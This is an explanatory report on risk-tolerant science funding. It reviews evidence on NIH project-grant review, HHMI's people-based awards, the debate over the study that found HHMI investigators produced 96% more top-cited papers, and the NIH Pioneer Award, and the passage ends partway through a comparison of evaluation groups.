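# Evidence on risk-tolerant science funding from HHMI, DARPA and grant lotteries, and its use for AI safety research

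## How project grants are awarded and why they may disfavor risky research

A project grant funds a defined piece of research, which a scientist describes in advance and other scientists judge before the funder pays. Governments and foundations support a great deal of science this way. Critics say that this method disfavors risky research, meaning work that will probably fail but would matter greatly if it succeeded. Some funders have therefore tried other methods: long awards to people instead of projects, research programs run by one manager with wide powers, rules that let a single reviewer or official overrule the others, and lotteries among acceptable proposals. Each method responds to a complaint about project grants, so this report begins with how those grants work and whether the complaints are true.

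The best-known complaint concerns Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah. In 1980 he applied for a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. One part of his application proposed testing whether a chosen gene in a mammalian cell could be altered by inserting a modified piece of DNA, which would have to find and replace the matching stretch of the genome. According to the University of Utah, the reviewers doubted that this part would succeed. Continuum reports that they called it "not worthy of pursuit". Capecchi moved money from his other projects into the work anyway. If it had failed, he could have lost all his research funding, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41*. When he applied again four years later, the reviewers approved the grant and told him they were glad he had ignored their advice.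 He shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in medicine with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies (HHMI, 2007).

The story has limits as evidence. NIH money did pay for the work, though NIH didn't intend it to, and a second group led by Smithies reached the same technique, so the field might only have been delayed if the work had stopped. We also rarely hear about scientists who ignored similar advice and got nothing. Yet the belief that project grants disfavor risky research is close to universal. Azoulay (2023) remarks in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* that few topics produce as much agreement. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) still found surprisingly little evidence for the belief, and set out to provide some in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*

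### From proposal to renewal

NIH's standard project grant is the R01, which scientists more or less have to win to keep a US biomedical laboratory running. The applicant chooses the question, and NIH sends the application to a "study section", a review panel of about twenty scientists in that area. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes the next steps. Before the meeting, the two to five members with the closest expertise read the proposal, write critiques and give preliminary scores. As of 2023, they scored significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment separately, then gave an overall impact score from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). NIH told them to base the overall score on the whole application rather than add up the separate scores.

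At the meeting, the whole panel discusses the proposal, the assigned reviewers may change their scores, and the other members add theirs. NIH averages the scores, rounds the result to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten. It also gives each R01 application a percentile by ranking it against the others that the same panel reviewed. An advisory council considers the scores and critiques, and the institute's director decides whether to fund the proposal. For decades the institutes mostly funded proposals in order of score until the money ran out, and departed from that order about one time in twenty.

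The funding line, which NIH calls the "payline," was the point where the money ran out. It could be strict, as in 2022, when the payline at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases was 12 percent for most R01 applicants and 16 percent for new ones.

When a grant ends after a few years, the scientist may apply to renew it for another cycle. A panel scores the renewal application too, and can now consider the papers from the first cycle. NIH renewed 45.2% of the grant cycles that Azoulay and Greenblatt examined, but only 16.1% of new applications succeeded in 2015, so an investigator with a running grant has a lot to lose. Many academic scientists also pay their own salaries out of grants, and a failed renewal may close the laboratory.

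NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on funding lines, starting with the January 2026 round of council meetings. About half of the institutes had used them. Institutes must now weigh the reviews as a whole alongside their priorities, the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread of grants and the available budget. NIH lists taking risks among its reasons for the change. In a joint statement by thirteen institute directors, Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives*, several expected little to differ in practice because they had never gone by score alone.

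NIH made a further proposal in August 2026. Applicants, program staff and advisory councils would no longer see a numerical score, only whether a proposal was in the top quarter, the second quarter or neither (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*). Panels would still average their scores to assign these categories. NIH is taking comments until October 13, 2026. All the measurements of NIH grants below predate these changes.

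### What an average leaves out

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on a scale where 10 is best (the reverse of NIH's). The first proposal receives 7, 7 and 7, an average of 7.0. The second receives 10, 8 and 2, which averages 6.7. If the funder supports proposals that average at least 6.8, it funds the first and rejects the second, even though one reviewer gave the second the top score and nobody was enthusiastic about the first.

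Whether that is a mistake depends on why the reviewers disagreed. The reviewer who gave a 2 may have disliked an unfamiliar approach, or may have been the only one to notice that the experiment cannot work, and the average score is the same either way.

Carson and his co-authors tested how much weight scientists would give to disagreement among reviewers. They wrote to 6,678 researchers who had held NIH grants between 2012 and 2016 and randomly assigned them to one of two experiments. In the first, which 313 people completed, each participant acted as the funder and ranked four proposals in each of four rounds. Each proposal had the title and abstract of a real NIH grant and thirty invented reviewer scores. The experimenters varied the average and spread of these scores independently of the proposal's content. A participant who agreed with NIH's rule would have considered the average and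 ignored the spread.

On the whole, participants counted disagreement among reviewers in a proposal's favor, but gave it roughly a tenth of the weight of the average score. A rise of one standard deviation in the average score raised the chance that a participant chose a proposal by 18 percentage points, from a base of 33 percent. A rise of one standard deviation in the variance of the scores, with the average held constant, raised it by 1.8 points. For example, a proposal with an average of 6.3 and widely scattered scores moved ahead of one with an average of 6.5 on which reviewers nearly agreed.

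Participants whose own research was close to a proposal's subject gave more weight to disagreement among reviewers, while those far from the subject gave it almost none. This runs against the usual worry that specialists are the conservative ones. Participants valued ordinary disagreement but showed no special preference for proposals that split reviewers into two opposed camps, so the example above of 10, 8 and 2 may be more extreme than what they had in mind.

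In the second experiment, 250 other scientists built a portfolio of four proposals and then learned that they could fund only three. They tended to drop a proposal with widely varying scores. When the budget grew instead, they did not use the extra money to add such a proposal. This fits the common claim that tight budgets make funders cautious, but it does not support the idea that more money alone would lead them to take more risks.

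Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to four sets of review scores, some of them from real competitions. The preferences of the closer experts changed about 10% of the funding decisions, and those of the whole sample changed 4 to 6%. At NIH's scale, changes of this size would affect billions of dollars a year. The experiment did not test whether the substituted projects would have turned out better. Only about 9% of the people contacted completed either study, no real money was at stake, and a preference for disagreement among invented scores does not show that someone can pick successful projects. There is little experimental work on this question. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) finds that the way individual evaluations are combined into decisions is especially unexplored.

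Panel meetings may also put novel proposals at a disadvantage. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a study of ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder whose reviewers score proposals alone before a panel meets. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meeting, however, a novel proposal was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than a conventional one with the same average score in the same call, against an overall success rate of 21.4%. The disadvantage therefore arose in the discussion or in the choices that followed it. One possible explanation comes from an experiment by Lane and colleagues (2022), cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt, which suggests that reviewers lower their scores after seeing a colleague's low score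 more than they raise them after seeing a high one.

### The size of the penalty on risk

The largest test of the complaint that project grants disfavor risky research is Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of NIH R01 renewals. They asked whether grants that had already funded riskier work were less likely to be renewed. Comparing risky and safe proposals at the first application would have been a better test, but NIH does not release the proposals it rejects. Their data cover 103,164 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015, held by 37,222 investigators.

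Since there is no agreed measure of scientific risk, they used four, all based on the papers that a grant produced. Two use citations, and the other two measure how unusual the pairs of subject keywords on each paper are. Professional indexers at the National Library of Medicine attach about twelve of these keywords to each paper.

| Measure of risk | How it works | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
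|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The distance in citation rank between the grant's most cited and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower (a fall of 20.5%) |
| Disruption | How far later papers cite the grant's most disruptive paper while ignoring the work it drew on | 11.1 points lower (24.4%) |
| Pivoting | The share of keyword pairs new to the investigator in the past five years | 6.9 points lower (15.2%) |
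| Standing out | The share of keyword pairs absent from the proposals of other grantees of the same institute and panel that year | 4.0 points lower (9.5%) |

These gaps remain after adjusting for the investigator's age, degree, citations and earlier funding, the institution, the year and the panel. Some shrink when Azoulay and Greenblatt also adjust for the number and quality of papers published during the grant. The penalty for pivoting was similar even when the investigator had announced the change of direction in the original proposal and NIH had agreed to fund it.

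The gap was wider for investigators on their first R01 and narrower for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though the estimates for the second group are imprecise. Azoulay and Greenblatt see this as a sign that the penalty is excessive. They argue that funders should be most willing to explore newcomers' ideas because panels know least about what those ideas might be worth. They make the same argument about very novel subjects, but the evidence there is weaker. The penalty grew with novelty for pivoting and standing out but not clearly for the other two measures, and their revised abstract describes this only as a tendency.

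If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants they approve should be better than average. Patent citations offer some evidence of this. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that later patents cited more often, on all four measures, although for extreme outcomes the relation reversed after adjusting for productivity in the first grant cycle.

The study reports only a robust association. A panel that declines to renew a grant with one well-known paper and several obscure ones may be punishing risk, or it may have noticed that some of the work was poor. A risky idea that failed is hard to distinguish afterwards from a weak one. The study also assumes that investigators who took risks in a grant's first cycle would have continued to do so in the next, and it groups those who never applied for renewal with those whom NIH turned down. The data exclude grants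 without publications and proposals that NIH initially rejected, which probably hides part of the penalty. On balance, the study makes a penalty at renewal likely, but its size is uncertain, as is how much of it a sensible funder would want to keep.

Scientists may be overconfident about their own projects, in which case some skepticism from reviewers is useful. Riskier projects are also not always more important. The Human Genome Project, for example, was valuable and very likely to succeed.

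Much of the literature measures only novelty, which is different from risk. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, novel work (papers whose keyword pairs had first appeared anywhere in the previous three years) was more likely to win renewal. Most of the studies that Franzoni and Veugelers survey suggest instead that novelty hurts a proposal's chances. They include an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which the most novel proposals drew worse reviews, and studies of Swiss and European funders whose programs were meant for bold research. Both findings can be true, because renewal panels see only novel work that has already produced papers, and such work is no longer very risky.

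Some of the bias against risky research may arise before review, because applicants who expect panels to punish risk will propose safe work. Studies of submitted proposals will miss this effect. When the organizers of Fast Grants, a program of quick grants, surveyed scientists it had supported, 78% said they would change their research significantly if they were free of grant agencies' demands.

### Do the scores predict anything?

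Another complaint is that the same proposal may succeed or fail depending on who reviews it. Pier and colleagues simulated NIH review with real NIH reviewers and real proposals, and found low agreement among the reviewers (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). Five proposals near the top of the ranking also had exactly the same average score, which made it harder to choose between them. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, trace part of the disagreement between reviewers to their judgments of a proposal's risks, which dominated the evaluations. Reviewers' general leniency predicted their scores, but their tolerance for risk did not.

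Noisy scores could still contain information. The most favorable evidence comes from a 2015 paper by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, reproduced in full in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. They examined whether better scores predicted better results among 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Because good scores might simply go to famous people, they compared grants from the same panel and year whose applicants had similar publications, degrees, earlier grants and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 7.3% fewer publications and 14.8% fewer citations. The relation was stronger for highly cited papers, with 19.1% fewer in the most cited 1% of their year and 22.1% fewer in the top 0.1%.

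Lauer and colleagues (2015) argued that scores are a poor guide to which funded grants will be productive, and Fang and colleagues (2016) argued the same using Li and Agha's own data. Their view is largely compatible with Li and Agha's. Across more than a hundred thousand grants, those with better scores are clearly more productive on average, but individual results vary so much that scores are little help in choosing between two grants. Grants in Li and Agha's sample had a median of 116 citations, a mean of 291 and a standard deviation of 574.

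Differences in review scores matter more near the top of the scale. Grants with scores near the very top produced about 0.05 more papers per grant in the most cited 0.1% than those near the 10th percentile, enough to double the average. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was 0.0004. Panels can apparently recognize some outstanding proposals but are much less able to tell the merely good ones apart, which is one argument for choosing among those by lottery.

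Li and Agha saw their result as evidence against the idea that NIH systematically rejects the best risky work, because better scores were associated with more hits all the way to the top of the range. This inference is reasonable for the proposals that NIH funded but weaker for those it didn't. A proposal with scores of 10, 8 and 2 is usually missing from such data because its average score keeps it from being funded. About 1% of the sample had percentiles worse than 50 and were funded only because officials made an exception. Among these few grants, worse scores were associated with more citations, so at least some of the proposals that panels scored poorly were better than their scores indicated.

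### Selection, treatment and citations

Nearly every study of how to fund science faces two difficulties. The first is that funders choose whom to support. If scientists who hold a generous award do better work than others, the funder may have picked better scientists (a selection effect), or the award may have changed what they did (a treatment effect). This problem affects comparisons of NIH grantees with HHMI investigators, whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports for renewable terms of several years. A funder that wants to copy the award needs to know the treatment effect, because it can copy the rules but may not attract the same people.

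The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 to fund high-risk research, but Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found that applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win its grants. They also compared how winners' and losers' work changed after the decision. For senior scientists, the grant made no significant difference to novelty. Junior winners' work became more novel relative to that of junior losers, but Franzoni and Veugelers explain that part of this gap arose because the losers retreated from highly novel research after their rejection, perhaps to prepare a safer application for the next round. The gap therefore overstates how much the grants increased the novelty of junior winners' work.

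Funders have seldom assigned money randomly among similar applicants. Doing so would remove the selection effect but not this last problem, because applicants who lose the draw can also change course.

The other difficulty is measuring good science, which researchers generally do by counting citations. Citations are plentiful and comparable within a field and year, but a well-known scientist may collect more of them for the same work. They also reflect the attention of other scientists, which is only loosely related to whether a treatment works or a theory is true. Timing is a particular problem for risky research. Wang and colleagues (2017) found that papers combining earlier work in unusual ways were both more likely to become highly cited and more likely to receive few or no citations. These papers also took longer to become highly cited and appeared in less prestigious journals. A study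 that counts citations after two or three years will tend to undervalue such papers.

Renewal panels see results over an even shorter period. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, 20.8% of the papers that acknowledged a grant came out more than a year after its funding ended, generally too late for the panel deciding on renewal. Projects that fail completely may produce no papers, and citation counts then omit them, which makes a risky portfolio look safer than it was.

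## HHMI investigators compared with NIH project grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organization, employs its investigators directly, and Mario Capecchi was one of them. The program is the best-known example of people-based funding, which supports a researcher for a period of years and leaves them free to choose and change their work. Much of the case for such funding rests on one study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which found that HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH. Its most often quoted figure is that they produced 96% more papers among the most cited 1% of their year.

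HHMI chooses scientists who are already outstanding, so selection may explain part of the difference. Manso had separately developed a theory of why such an award might work, and the study was designed to test it.

### Why tolerating failure might encourage exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a funder and a worker over two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can use a conventional method, try a new one or do nothing, and the funder sees only the result. Both know how often the conventional method succeeds. The new method is less likely to succeed on the first attempt, but a success would show that it is probably better. Exploitation means using the conventional method in both periods. Exploration means trying the new method first, then keeping it if it succeeds or returning to the conventional one if it fails.

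A hypothetical example shows why exploration can be worthwhile. Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time, while the new method is equally likely to be one that works 80% of the time or one that never works. The new method's chance of success at the first attempt is therefore 40%. A worker who exploits can expect 1.0 successes over two periods. A worker who explores can expect 0.4 in the first period and 0.62 in the second, by keeping the new method if it worked and otherwise switching to the conventional one. The total is 1.02, slightly more than from exploiting, even though the first attempt will probably fail. In general, if *p* is the conventional method's chance of success, *q* the new method's chance at the first attempt and *r* its chance after one success, exploration produces more expected successes whenever *q* is greater than *p* / (1 + *r* − *p*), which is 38.5% in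 this example.

If the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period, exploitation yields 0.75 successes on average and exploration 0.72, so a worker who wants successes will choose exploitation. A bonus for early success also encourages exploitation, since the conventional method is more likely to earn it. Rewarding success in the second period is better, because the explorer achieves it 62% of the time and the exploiter only 50%.

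Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success in the second. The later reward also discourages the worker from sitting idle, which tolerance of failure alone would not do. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the cheapest contract may even pay for early failure, because failure is then the clearest sign that the worker tried something new. Under such a contract, someone who fails twice can earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

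The funder has to promise all this in advance. A series of one-period contracts works as well as a long contract for conventional work, but it always does worse for exploration and sometimes cannot work at all. Rewarding early success encourages the worker to use the conventional method, rewarding early failure encourages idleness, and the worker has no reason to count on a later reward that the funder has not committed to.

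Manso found that the threat of dismissal discourages exploration when workers are tempted to play safe, but encourages it when they are tempted to do nothing. Tolerance of failure therefore suits people who are more likely to be cautious than lazy, as scientists who have just won a fierce competition probably are. Prompt feedback helps explorers in either case, because they learn sooner which ideas to drop.

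The working-paper version of the HHMI study, first issued in 2009, extends the model to let scientists change projects. With the numbers above, a scientist who must stay with one project for both periods can expect 0.8 successes from the new method and 1.0 from the conventional one, and so will propose the conventional one. If the scientist can switch after a failure, the new method is the better choice. A funder that holds scientists to their proposals can therefore discourage exploration even if its reviewers are unbiased.

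Bengt Holmström had recommended tolerance for a different reason, arguing in 1989 that results in innovative work are too noisy to base pay on, which favors a flat salary. Ederer and Manso compared pay schemes in a laboratory experiment on business strategy. Participants who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success explored more than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. This supports combining tolerance with later rewards over tolerance alone, although the participants were not risking their careers.

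### HHMI's rules in the 1990s and in 2026

HHMI's rules in the 1990s, as Azoulay and colleagues describe them, closely matched this theory, though HHMI did not design its program around it.

| Element of the theory | HHMI in the 1990s | NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of early failure | A lenient first review | A first review like any other |
| Reward for late success | A stricter second review | Renewal that depends on recent results |
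| Commitment | A term of three, five or seven years, with two more years of declining support for those who lose the appointment | A typical term of three to five years, after which the money stops |
| Good feedback | An oral defense before leading scientists, and annual meetings with other investigators | Written critiques that vary in depth and quality |
| Freedom to switch | Support for "people, not projects" | Support for a project described in advance |

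The length of the first term depended only on academic rank, and 70% of the investigators in the study received five-year terms. For each review, they submitted a short research plan and their five most notable papers from the past five years. They published an average of 29 papers in the five years after appointment, so most of their papers did not affect renewal, and a few abandoned projects would have hardly hurt their chances.

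HHMI was more lenient at the first review, ending 15.5% of appointments compared with 28.3% at the second. Scientists with more papers, or more highly cited papers, were no more likely to keep their appointments at the first review. At the second, each additional paper in the top 1% by citations raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points, roughly twice the effect of an additional paper of any kind. These estimates rest on few departures, 11 around the first review and 17 at the second.

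HHMI and NIH funding periods differed less than the study suggests. Its introduction gives three years as the typical length of an R01. José Luis Ricón objects on his blog Nintil that fewer than 10% of R01s ran for three years or less, and that the study reached its figure by pooling grants from several decades. This does not affect the difference in how the two funders treated failure.

HHMI has since made its terms more generous. In 2018, it lengthened the standard first term from five years to seven, and each new investigator received about $8 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. Harvard Medical School says each investigator in the latest cohort receives roughly $11 million over seven years, including salary, benefits, a research budget and equipment. HHMI will renew an appointment indefinitely if the reviews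 go well. Its scientific leaders decide after a panel assesses the work, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. An investigator who loses the appointment normally keeps a full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years, under HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*.

HHMI has also changed how it selects investigators. In the 1990s universities nominated candidates, and most of those chosen were close to a tenure decision. Scientists now apply in an open competition that HHMI holds every five years. According to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*, applicants must have held an independent faculty post for at least seven years, and there is no upper limit on career stage. HHMI has a separate program for younger scientists, with five-year terms that it may renew once. The evidence from the 1990s therefore concerns people who were selected differently and were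 often earlier in their careers than today's investigators.

### Seventy-three investigators and 393 prize winners

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, leaving out three who had withdrawn voluntarily. The researchers had no information on the runners-up, who would have been the obvious comparison group. HHMI's reviewers also gave candidates letter grades instead of numerical scores, so the researchers could not compare candidates just above and just below a cut-off.

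They instead used 393 winners of five early-career prizes: the Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen scholarships. Juries of senior scientists award these to promising people in the same fields. Each prize is worth about a third of a typical R01, so the winners still needed NIH grants to build a laboratory.

Before the appointments, the HHMI investigators already had an average of 8.5 papers in the most cited 1% of their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. They had also received more NIH money, about $1.5 million each compared with $1.1 million.

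The study followed both groups until 2006. It counted how many of their papers reached the top quarter, top 5% and top 1% by citations among life-science papers published the same year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. It also counted how many of each scientist's papers ranked higher than their best earlier paper or lower than their worst. To see whether scientists had changed direction, the researchers measured how new their papers' subject keywords were to science, how much their later keywords overlapped with earlier ones, and how wide a range of journals cited their work.

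### Propensity weighting and difference-in-differences

To make the groups more alike, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment, called the propensity score (*p*). They based it on the scientist's papers as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, sex, degree, year of degree and type of laboratory, and on the number of candidates the university could nominate. When the method is used to estimate the award's effect on the kind of scientist HHMI appoints, each HHMI investigator has a weight of 1 and each control has a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*). A control with an estimated 20% chance of appointment gets a weight of 0.25, and one with an 80% chance gets 4.

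The second of these controls therefore gets sixteen times the weight of the first. A few controls who closely resemble HHMI investigators get much of the weight, so the result depends heavily on how their careers happened to turn out. Four HHMI investigators had records that no control could match, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 69 investigators and 348 controls.

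Weighting cannot adjust for anything missing from the data. A second method, difference-in-differences, partly addresses this by comparing how much each group changed. Suppose HHMI investigators went from 2 top papers a year to 4, while controls went from 1 to 1.5. The first group's output doubled and the second's grew by half, so the method attributes a gain of a third to the award (2 divided by 1.5 is about 1.33). Any lasting difference between the groups, such as talent or ambition, cancels out. The method is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the award.

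That assumption was doubtful because the HHMI investigators had been unusually productive just before their appointments. If part of this was a temporary burst, it inflated their baseline and made their later gain look too small. The researchers' preferred estimate combines the two methods by comparing changes between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006 and giving the most weight to controls whose earlier records resembled those of HHMI investigators.

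### What happened after appointment

The study's tables give effects on a logarithmic scale. Converting them to percentages shows how much more HHMI investigators published than the controls under each method.

| Papers | Unweighted comparison | Propensity weighting | Plain difference-in-differences | Weighted difference-in-differences (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
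| Top 25% by citations | 67% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 5% | 108% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 162% | 126% | 44% | 97% |
| Bottom 25% | 20% | 17% | 21% | 17% |

The well-known 96% is the last figure in the "top 1%" row, though the study's results section gives it as 97%. Ricón prefers to present it alongside the plain difference-in-differences estimate, which he reads as 43%. Both estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 8% to 92% for the lower one and 23% to 215% for the higher one. The pattern of the gain is better supported than its size. Under every method, the gain was largest among the most cited papers, and no estimate for the bottom quarter is statistically distinguishable from zero.

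The two groups' output was about the same for three years after appointment, and HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. This fits a theory in which people first spend time on things that may not work. The researchers also asked eight current and former investigators about the delay. Some had started new projects at once, while others had waited until HHMI renewed their first term.

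The study's introduction reports that HHMI investigators published 35% more papers that did worse than their previous worst, and its tables give between 31% and 41%, depending on the method. Papers that beat a scientist's previous best rose by a similar amount, 35% to 49%. The increase in failures matters to the argument because merely picking the best scientists should not make them fail more often.

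This is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it sounds, because HHMI investigators published more papers of every kind, and someone who publishes more will have more bad papers without taking any extra risk. With propensity weighting, the number of papers that ranked below an investigator's least cited paper from before the appointment rose by 37%, and the number of all papers rose by 25%. That is not a large difference given the uncertainty in both estimates. A quite ordinary paper could also count as a failure. Before Iva Greenwald of Columbia University became an HHMI investigator, her least cited paper was at the 52nd percentile. Three later papers at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles therefore counted as failures, although she also published three in the top 1%.

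The evidence that investigators changed their subjects is more direct. Their earlier and later keywords overlapped about 10% less than the controls' did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also slightly newer to science. Ricón takes the preferred estimate to mean 0.027 years, or about ten days. If the researchers used the same logarithmic scale as for papers, the difference would be about seven months, which is still modest against an average keyword age of 23 years. The estimate is not statistically significant in a plain difference-in-differences analysis.

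HHMI investigators could still apply to NIH, and between 2003 and 2008 they submitted 3.2 R01 applications on average, compared with 5.1 for the controls. NIH panels gave their applications worse scores than the controls' (178 against 162, on a scale from 100, the best, to 500). The researchers take this as a sign that panels resist exploratory work, but they admit that scientists with HHMI money may have put less effort into their applications.

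### A shrewd jury

HHMI's jury first narrowed the list mainly on measurable achievements, then examined each remaining candidate's record and plans in depth. The researchers could reproduce much of the first step but little of the second. Their best model for predicting who was appointed had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means the data don't help and 1 means perfect prediction. Ricón doubts that the rest of the decision was luck. If it had been, the lookalikes would have been a fair comparison despite the low value. He thinks nobody could identify future HHMI investigators from such data without at least reading their papers or meeting them.

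Ricón compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their past returns. Among a hundred managers with excellent records, some are skilled and others have been lucky. Their records look identical at selection, but the lucky managers' returns fall afterwards. If the jury could distinguish skill from luck but the statistical model did not capture the difference, the heavily weighted controls would include too many lucky scientists. He points out that the controls' output of top papers did decline after the appointment date, and that the study does not explain why.

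The 44% figure is too low if the HHMI investigators had a temporary burst, and the 97% figure is too high if the heavily weighted controls had one. Both figures are too high if the jury recognized people whose best work was still to come, because neither method can adjust for a difference that had not yet appeared in anyone's record.

Azoulay and colleagues replied that before appointment, the two groups' papers were equally novel and drew citations from an equally wide range of journals, so the jury had apparently not selected people already known for exploring. They also noted that similar juries, often with some of the same members, had chosen the prize winners, and that universities made the nominations, so adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated accordingly. Azoulay and colleagues concede that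 they cannot rule out that the jury was skilled at spotting scientists "destined to push the scientific frontier outward."

In the unadjusted data, HHMI investigators already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the controls before appointment, and about 3 times as many afterwards. The gap took several years to widen, which suggests that a trend already under way was not the only cause. A better environment could plausibly explain the change, but so could a jury that judged scientists' long-term prospects well.

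Ricón found no attempt to challenge the study among its more than 400 citations, which troubled him because the claim was so large. No independent group appears to have repeated the analysis since, with either the runners-up or a later cohort. Ricón concludes that the data are compatible with a 96% gain but do not justify much confidence in it.

### Money, status and students

Even if the award caused the gain, the reason may be something other than tolerance of failure, and money is the hardest alternative to dismiss. HHMI investigators had large research budgets on top of whatever they won from NIH, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the program made scientists more productive or only paid for more output. They suggest that good ideas may be scarce, in which case papers per dollar is the wrong measure,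 and they note that the changes in research direction do not depend on the volume of papers. They also mention a study of NIH grants by Jacob and Lefgren in which extra funding had little effect on citations, but warn against applying it to scientists of this caliber. The study has no comparison group with as much money as HHMI investigators but under NIH's rules, so it cannot show what a funder would gain by changing its rules while keeping the same budget.

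The effect of status is easier to test. Other scientists may cite a paper more because its author holds the honor of an HHMI appointment. To isolate this effect, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) looked in *Matthew* at papers that investigators had published before their appointments. HHMI's money and freedom could not have improved those papers, so any later rise in citations had to come from how people saw the author. The researchers paired each paper with a very similar one by a scientist who had been a close contender for the award, then compared citations before and after the appointment.

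The citation boost from becoming an HHMI investigator was small and brief. The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump* reports 12% more citations than expected, across more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators. Status appeared to matter considerably more when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the scientist but not of the individual paper, which suggests that studies without the second adjustment exaggerate its effect. The boost was greatest where readers had most reason to be unsure of a paper's quality: for recent papers, new areas of research, less prominent journals and, as MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* reports, younger researchers with lower profiles.

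This isn't quite enough reason to set status aside, as the HHMI study does. The papers it counts were published after the appointment and were often on unfamiliar subjects, and status helps most when a paper is new and its subject unfamiliar. A 12% rise in citations can also increase the number of papers above a fixed citation threshold by more than 12%. If doubling the threshold leaves only a quarter as many papers above it, for example, the increase is about 25%. Status could therefore explain a fair part of a 44% gain in top papers, but probably not a 97% gain. Status may also affect other honors. About a third of the HHMI investigators joined the National Academy of Sciences, compared with 4% of the controls, but many of the academy's voting members were HHMI investigators, and the researchers put little weight on this result.

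The last alternative explanation is that the award attracted better students. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 scientists who later won one of the early-career prizes, while the 393 controls trained 90. Azoulay and colleagues accept that talented young scientists with a taste for exploration probably sought out HHMI laboratories. This would benefit those laboratories, but partly at the expense of others that would have had the same students. A funder that gave every laboratory similar terms could not reproduce this benefit.

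The researchers had other reasons to doubt that the program would expand easily. HHMI appointed only scientists of exceptional promise, and the same freedom might do less for others. Its reviews also required a lot of time from eminent scientists, whose advice might get worse if they had many more people to assess.

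## The NIH Pioneer Award and other long grants to people

HHMI's results might not apply to a public funder, but NIH has run a similar scheme. According to NIH's *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations*, the agency started the Director's Pioneer Award in 2004 as an experiment, after biomedical researchers complained that the R01 process discouraged risk-taking. R01 applicants had to supply detailed experimental plans and preliminary data showing their approach could work. Many researchers also believed that a scientist's past innovations reliably predicted future ones and should count heavily in selection.

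Pioneer applicants therefore submit a résumé and a broad account of what they want to study. According to José Luis Ricón on Nintil, the award pays about $700,000 a year for five years, compared with roughly $1 million a year at HHMI. Pioneers must spend half of their time on the funded research, while HHMI investigators must spend three quarters of theirs on research of any kind. NIH considered 840 scientists for the 2005 awards. In 2006, three groups of experts assessed 465 applicants, according to the NIH Record. No more than about 3% succeeded in either year.

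Funding people and funding projects differ in degree. R01 panels notice an applicant's reputation, and HHMI's reviewers consider whether a candidate's plans are worthwhile. Ricón guesses that NIH gives the person 20% of the weight and the project 80%, and that HHMI gives the person 70%. Some scientists also hold several kinds of grant at once. Feng Zhang, an HHMI investigator since 2018, received a Pioneer Award in 2020 and R01s in 2019 and 2020.

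### Per person, per dollar and in the top tail

Admirers of HHMI and the Pioneer Award claim both that the science they funded was good and that it would not have happened without them. An evaluation compared the 35 Pioneers chosen from 2004 to 2006 with four other groups, using citations and experts' ratings of their papers. One group was unsuccessful finalists for the award, and NIH describes the other three in its slides on the evaluation.

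| Comparison group | Number | What the comparison can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R01 holders with similar characteristics, in similar fields | 35 | Whether Pioneers achieve more than similar scientists | Pioneers have larger grants |
| Random R01 portfolios costing as much as the Pioneer awards | 30 portfolios, averaging 85 grants | Whether ordinary grants would achieve as much for the same money | Pioneers may be better scientists than the average R01 holder |
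| HHMI investigators from the 2005 competition | 39 | How two people-based awards compare | HHMI selects differently and supports people for longer |
| Pioneer finalists who did not win | Not listed in the slides | What similar applicants do without the award | NIH may have picked the best finalists |

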